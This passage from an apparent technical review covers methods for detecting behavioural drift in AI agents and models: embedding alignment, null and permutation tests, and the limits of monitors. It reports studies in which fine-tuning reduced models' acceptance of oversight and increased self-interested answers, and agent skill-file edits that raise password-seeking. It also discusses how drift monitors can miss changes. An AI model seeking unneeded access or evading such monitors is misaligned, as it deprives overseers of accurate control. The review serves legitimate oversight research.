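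Researchers with action logs can do better by running the same stored trajectories through the old and the new observer and using those as anchors. The trajectories are fixed, so any difference between a trajectory's two vectors comes from the observer. If all the old logs are available, researchers can even recompute every old vector with the new observer and skip the alignment. Rotation is useful when the old logs are gone, when recomputing the vectors would take too many resources, or when old probes need to work on the new vectors.

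#### How well a rotation can work

Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Embedding Models Meet*, using film vectors retrained each month on the latest six months of ratings. They trained classifiers to predict genres from the original vectors, then applied the classifiers to later versions. Rotating the new vectors worked better than fitting an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch them. Three methods that changed the training did better still, but they have to be in place before retraining.

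They also proved a limit on the remaining error. If the dot products between pairs of vectors differ between the two versions by at most δ (as a root mean square), then after the best rotation

average squared distance ≤ √(2D) · δ

where D is the number of coordinates. With D = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.02, or a typical distance of at most 0.14. With D = 512 it is 0.32, or a distance of 0.57, which is large for vectors of length 1. The guarantee is therefore weak for vectors with many coordinates, although the actual error may be much smaller. The error on anchors that played no part in fitting the rotation is a more useful check.

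If the new vectors have fewer coordinates than the old ones, a version of the method described in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) preserves all the distances between them. If they have more coordinates, some of the information doesn't fit in the old space.

Even a perfect alignment removes only the effect of the observer. When Hamilton and colleagues searched a collection of all kinds of English books for the words that had changed most, scientific terms dominated the list because the mix of books had changed. When they used only fiction, "romance" was still among one method's ten most changed words because some book covers carried advertisements. An agent's vector can likewise change because its tasks have changed.

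Researchers can also avoid aligning the old and new vector spaces by comparing distances between agents within each version of the observer. If two agents were close together under the old observer and are far apart under the new one, a rotation can't be the reason. But the distance doesn't show which of the two agents moved.

### Modelling a strategy that changes

Another approach is to build the change into the model. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, describe a learning robot that repeatedly meets another agent. They assume that the other agent's strategy z stays the same within an episode but can change before the next:

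zᵢ₊₁ ~ p(zᵢ₊₁ | zᵢ, τᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the strategy in episode i and τᵢ is what the robot experienced in that episode. The robot never sees the strategy, so there are no labels to learn from. Instead, an encoder turns the previous episode into a code of eight numbers, and a decoder uses this code to predict what happens in the current one. Training maximises

Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ), where zᵢ = encoder(τᵢ₋₁)

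The states s, actions a and rewards r all come from episode i. The code therefore has to contain whatever the last episode reveals about the other agent's next strategy.

One test of the method used air hockey with two robot arms. After each shot, the attacker changed its aim to avoid the place where the defender had last blocked. A defender trained with ordinary reinforcement learning specialised in one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots. A defender using the learned code blocked 91%. Averaging all the attacker's shots would have helped little because the attacker kept changing its aim in response to the defender.

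To the defender, the attacker is part of the environment, so a change in the attacker's strategy appears in E rather than in the defender's own π. The method can't distinguish another agent's decision from any other hidden change between episodes. In one simulation, the hidden "strategy" was the position of a landing pad, which alternated between two places.

The method also relies on changes that follow a pattern. It can anticipate an attacker who always avoids the last block, but nothing in an agent's previous run predicts that its developer will install a new model overnight, so a code computed from that run will be out of date for the first run after the update. If the strategy changes in the middle of an episode, a single code for the whole episode is again a blend of the old and new strategies.

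The defender can also influence the strategies it is trying to predict. When Xie and colleagues gave it a bonus for blocking on the left, it learned to make the attacker shoot left 41% of the time, instead of about a third. This version was too brittle to play against people. A simpler version that didn't try to influence its opponent blocked 29 of 40 shots by a human expert, compared with 18 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

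*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) rewards the learning agent for keeping the other agent's predicted strategy the same from one episode to the next. Logs from such an agent would probably understate how much the other agent would change if left alone.

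## Measuring change in agents over time

If the same agent runs twice on the same tasks, its logs will differ, because language models choose their words partly at random. A difference between an agent's March and June logs is therefore evidence of change only if it is larger than the difference between two sets of logs from an unchanged agent. Measuring that baseline difference is called a *null test*.

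### How much an unchanged agent varies

An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between attempts. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave 500 programming tasks to three models in two harnesses, each at two randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Nothing changed between the ten runs of a configuration, but its highest and lowest success rates were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting randomness to zero didn't eliminate the variation, partly because the software that runs the models introduces small numerical differences.

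Qwen3-32B in one harness solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A team that got the first result in March and the second in June might attribute the improvement of five percentage points to an update when there had been none.

The ten runs of this agent had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.4, or about 2 points. Two runs of the unchanged agent will differ by three points or more about 13% of the time. With ten runs before an update and ten after, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 1.4 × √(2/10), or 0.63 points, and a three-point difference would be convincing evidence of a change.

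Agent vectors have the same problem. In the earlier example, where a run's vector is (1, 0) if the agent reads first and (0, 1) if it edits first, suppose the agent reads first in 20 of 25 runs in March and 17 of 25 in June. Its vector moves from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.68, 0.32), a distance of 0.17. But a distance can't be negative, so noise never averages out to zero. For an unchanged agent, the expected squared distance between two averages of n runs is

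E‖v₁ − v₂‖² = 2V/n

where V is the average squared distance of a single run's vector from the mean. If the agent really reads first 80% of the time in both months, V is 0.32 and the expected squared distance is 0.0256, which corresponds to a distance of 0.16. The apparent shift of 0.17 is about what an unchanged agent would produce.

Researchers who can't rerun the old agent can use a *permutation test*. They pool the runs from both months, shuffle the dates many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

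It is best to shuffle the dates only among runs of the same task, because the task strongly affects the log. Dar compared four models that checked the same 2,737 security warnings. The behaviour profiles of two different models on the same warning had an average cosine similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for one model on two different warnings. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a simple baseline, the average similarity between all pairs of an agent's runs on the same task. If old and new runs are about as similar to each other as the old runs are among themselves, there is little evidence of change.

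### Two versions of ChatGPT

In an early comparison of model versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions. As a small null test, they also ran each GPT-3.5 version twice, and only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed. The difference between the versions was therefore much larger than their random variation. The share of questions that GPT-3.5 answered rose by only two points, so tracking only this share would have missed most of the change.

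Some of the changes were harder to interpret. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed all text that wasn't code, they found that the success rate had risen from 52% to 70% over the same period.

They also tested an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. With GPT-4, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one case, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a format that the harness couldn't read. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model working better with the harness. A vector computed from these logs would probably have changed a lot, but it could have been wrong to interpret that change as the agent getting better at research.

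### A test that states its own precision

Most comparisons that find no change don't say how large a change they could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a test that does. By "disposition" he means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. The test measures three of them:

- *Self-interest*: whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need (30 questions, each in six wordings).
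- *Acceptance of oversight*: whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- *Harmful requests*: whether it refuses them (35 questions in one wording each).

Another language model classifies each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned answers between two versions of a model.

For the null test, 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, but in either direction, so the average difference was 0.6. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, and 2% to 16% came from the classifier. More questions would therefore improve the test more than a better classifier would.

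Kaplan defines the *minimum detectable drift* as the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. On self-interest, this minimum was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

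The same calculation works for action logs. If an agent reads first in 80% of its runs and the runs are independent, comparing 25 runs before an update with 25 after can reliably detect only changes of about 32 percentage points or more. With 400 runs before and 400 after, the minimum is 8 points. Detecting a change of 5 points takes about 1,000 runs before and 1,000 after.

A detectable change may still be too small to matter. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) suggests choosing a threshold for each application and uses 10 percentage points in an example about medical advice. A threshold is useful only if the test can detect changes of that size.

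#### Drift of known strength

To check that the test finds real changes, Kaplan trained both models further on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared each resulting model with a version trained only on correct answers, so that he wouldn't mistake effects of the extra training itself for effects of the harmful answers.

The table shows the change in aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points. The last column shows how far Qwen's hidden states had moved along a direction associated with seeking power, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful advice.

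| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, with reasoning | Qwen, without reasoning | Llama | Qwen's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unchanged when tested with reasoning on, and Kaplan could rule out a drift of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model's rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. A finding of no change therefore applies only to the settings tested. This matters for agents too, because Claude Code's default reasoning effort changed twice in the spring of 2026.

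The hidden states moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, but training on correct advice alone also moved them. In Qwen, this shift along the power-seeking direction was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful advice, although correct advice did not make the model's answers less aligned. Movement along a direction labelled with a harmful trait is therefore weak evidence of harmful behaviour unless researchers compare it with the effect of harmless training. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full movement on some traits. Using different test prompts changed the measurements by only 1% to 3%, so an error bar that covers only the choice of prompts would be far too small.

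An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, the model trained entirely on harmful advice showed no clear overall change (−2.6 points, interval −8.2 to +2.4), even though self-interest had worsened by about 18 points.

This is the most careful of the drift measurements described here, but results for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. That is as large as the smallest drift the test can detect, and the comparisons with reasoning turned on were made across different servers. Kaplan deliberately changed two small models and tested them with chat questions. He didn't test updates by a provider or the actions of agents at work.

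### Changes in an agent's instructions

Many agents get part of their instructions from *skill files*, text files that explain how to do a particular job, and some agents edit these files themselves. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, measure whether an edit makes an agent more likely to seek sensitive data, such as passwords. They treat this trait as a direction in the space of a text-embedding model:

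1. Embed the file before and after the edit, and scale both vectors to length 1.
2. Subtract the first from the second, and scale the difference to length 1.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts a label from −1 (much less data-seeking) to +1 (much more). Its weights w are the *trait vector*.

The score of a new edit is w · d + b, where d is the scaled difference and b is a constant.

The test used 68 edited versions of 63 public skill files, and each edit clearly increased or decreased the trait. For each edit, a regression fitted to the other 67 predicted the change in the trait. The predictions had the right sign for 62 of the 68 edits (91.2%), and their rank correlation with the labels was 0.82. A set of fixed text-matching rules got 63.2% of the signs right, and the language model GPT-5.4 got all of them right. The trait vector's advantage over GPT-5.4 is that it is fast and always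 gives the same edit the same score.

Most edits to real skill files are harmless, but none of the 68 edits in the experiment was neutral. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of a null test, and its 91.2% accuracy doesn't show how often routine edits would cause false alarms.

The score also depends little on the size of an edit. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, w is (0, 0.4) and b is 0. An edit that moves a file from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.38. One that moves it to (0.98, 0.20), about a third as far, scores 0.40. Leshin and colleagues suggest adding up the scores of successive edits to estimate a skill's current level of the trait, but a series of tiny edits could then outweigh one large edit.

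Most importantly, the method analyses an agent's instructions, not its actions. An agent may ignore a line in its skill file, or look for passwords without being told to. Testing whether the score predicts behaviour would require action logs from before and after each edit.

### A simulated stability index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an index for systems in which several agents work together. It combines 12 measures in four groups of three:

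ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

C is the consistency of responses, T is the stability of tool use, and I is the coordination between agents. B covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. Each of the four is the average of three scores between 0 (completely changed) and 1 (perfectly stable). The system's first 20 interactions are the baseline. An alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

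Using logs to compare tool choices and their order makes sense, but the index's weights can keep it from detecting a serious change. If tool use changed completely and everything else stayed the same, the index would be 0.30 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold and so would not trigger an alarm.

All 847 workflows in the paper were simulated, so its results follow from assumptions about how agents behave and aren't observed rates of drift. In the simulations, the median system showed detectable drift after 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for those that had drifted. Some of the comparisons are also circular. For example, drifted systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but the index that classified them as drifted already includes the rate of intervention.

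Researchers can study long interactions with real models instead. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a language model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds, with no set topic and no changes to their weights. They embedded the text of each block of ten rounds and measured its cosine distance from the first block. In 15 conversations with five models, the distance rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. Drift in Rath's simulation sped up over time, but the two settings are too different for one result to refute the other, since the models in the conversations had no tasks and the embeddings covered what they said rather than what they did.

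### Fitting new steps into old categories

Anyone who monitors agents for months has to decide what to do when new kinds of steps appear. Taxi, Dar's system for analysing logs, sorts steps into a *taxonomy*, a tree of named clusters. When new logs arrive, it assigns their steps to the existing clusters in one of three ways:

- *By distance*: each step goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, however far away that is.
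- *By text pattern*: each step goes to the first cluster whose pattern it matches, and stays unassigned if it matches none.
- *By description*: a small decision model picks the cluster whose description fits best, or answers "none of these".

Assignment by distance can create a false trend. In this invented example, an agent has started to delegate work to subagents, and "read" happens to be the cluster nearest to these new steps:

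| Share of steps | March, old taxonomy | June, old taxonomy | March, new taxonomy | June, new taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Edit | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Test | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Delegate | no such cluster | no such cluster | 0% | 20% |

According to the old taxonomy, the agent reads more than it used to. In fact it reads less.

Taxi can't prevent this mistake, but it lets researchers find and correct it. A published version of a taxonomy never changes, and any edit creates a new version. The logs are versioned separately, so researchers can apply the old taxonomy to new logs and the new taxonomy to old logs, as in the table. If they edited the old clusters directly, they couldn't tell whether a trend came from the agent or from the new definitions.

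Someone still has to notice when the taxonomy needs an update. Dar warns that an old taxonomy can "force a stale lens on new data". A growing share of unassigned steps would be one sign that the taxonomy is out of date. If every step is assigned to its nearest cluster, no step stays unassigned, so it would make sense to track how far new steps lie from their cluster's centre.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for monitors that compare an agent's reasoning with a stored baseline. When a provider releases a new model version, the operator has to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one. This avoids false alarms from an outdated baseline. But a monitor that compares the new version only with itself can't show what the update changed, so the old baseline and its logs are worth keeping for that comparison.

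### The missing experiment

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) tracks vectors for whole agents over several years, although it uses the agents' answers rather than their actions. Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that each imitated a member of the US Congress. All the agents used the same language model, but each could search only its own politician's tweets up to a given date. For each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, every agent answered 100 questions on each of three topics, 25 times per question. Bridgeford and Helm embedded the answers, averaged them and placed all agents at all dates in one shared space, so they did not need to align separate spaces.

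One study used a permutation test to decide whether an agent had changed between two dates. In simulations, the test wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents, somewhat more than the intended 5%. For questions about public health, the largest shifts came in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The rank correlation between the size of a shift and its closeness to the middle of that period was 0.51. For questions about sweets it was 0.01, so a general change in writing style is unlikely to explain the result. The method doesn't show which part of an agent has changed, but the model stayed the same here, so the tweets are the likely cause.

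No published study seems to have followed probes, clusters or trajectory embeddings of action logs through a real agent update. Zhao and colleagues compared 80 models, but not one agent before and after a change. Chen and colleagues compared real versions, but by their outputs. A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Keep the old and new versions of both the model and the harness, and test all four combinations to separate their effects.
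2. Run each combination ten times on the same 100 tasks, and reset the environment before every run. Run the old agent a second time, on another day and another server, as the null test.
3. Turn all the logs into vectors with one frozen observer model.
4. Have people label a sample of runs from each version without knowing which version produced them.
5. Add two changes with predictable effects: a rewording of the instructions that shouldn't matter, and an order to run the tests after every edit, which should.

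Researchers with access to the models' weights could also isolate the change in policy by scoring the same recorded steps with every version, as Fujikawa and colleagues do for their maps of agents.

The first check would be whether the agent vector moved further than it did in the null test. A more useful check would be whether the old interpretations still held. For example, a probe for "checks its work before submitting" might agree with the new human labels on 92% of the old agent's runs, 91% of its repeated runs and 74% of the new agent's runs. The probe would then need retraining, even if the agent vector had barely moved. If agreement on the new agent's runs stayed at 91% while the vector moved a long way, the agent would have changed, but the probe would still measure what its label describes.
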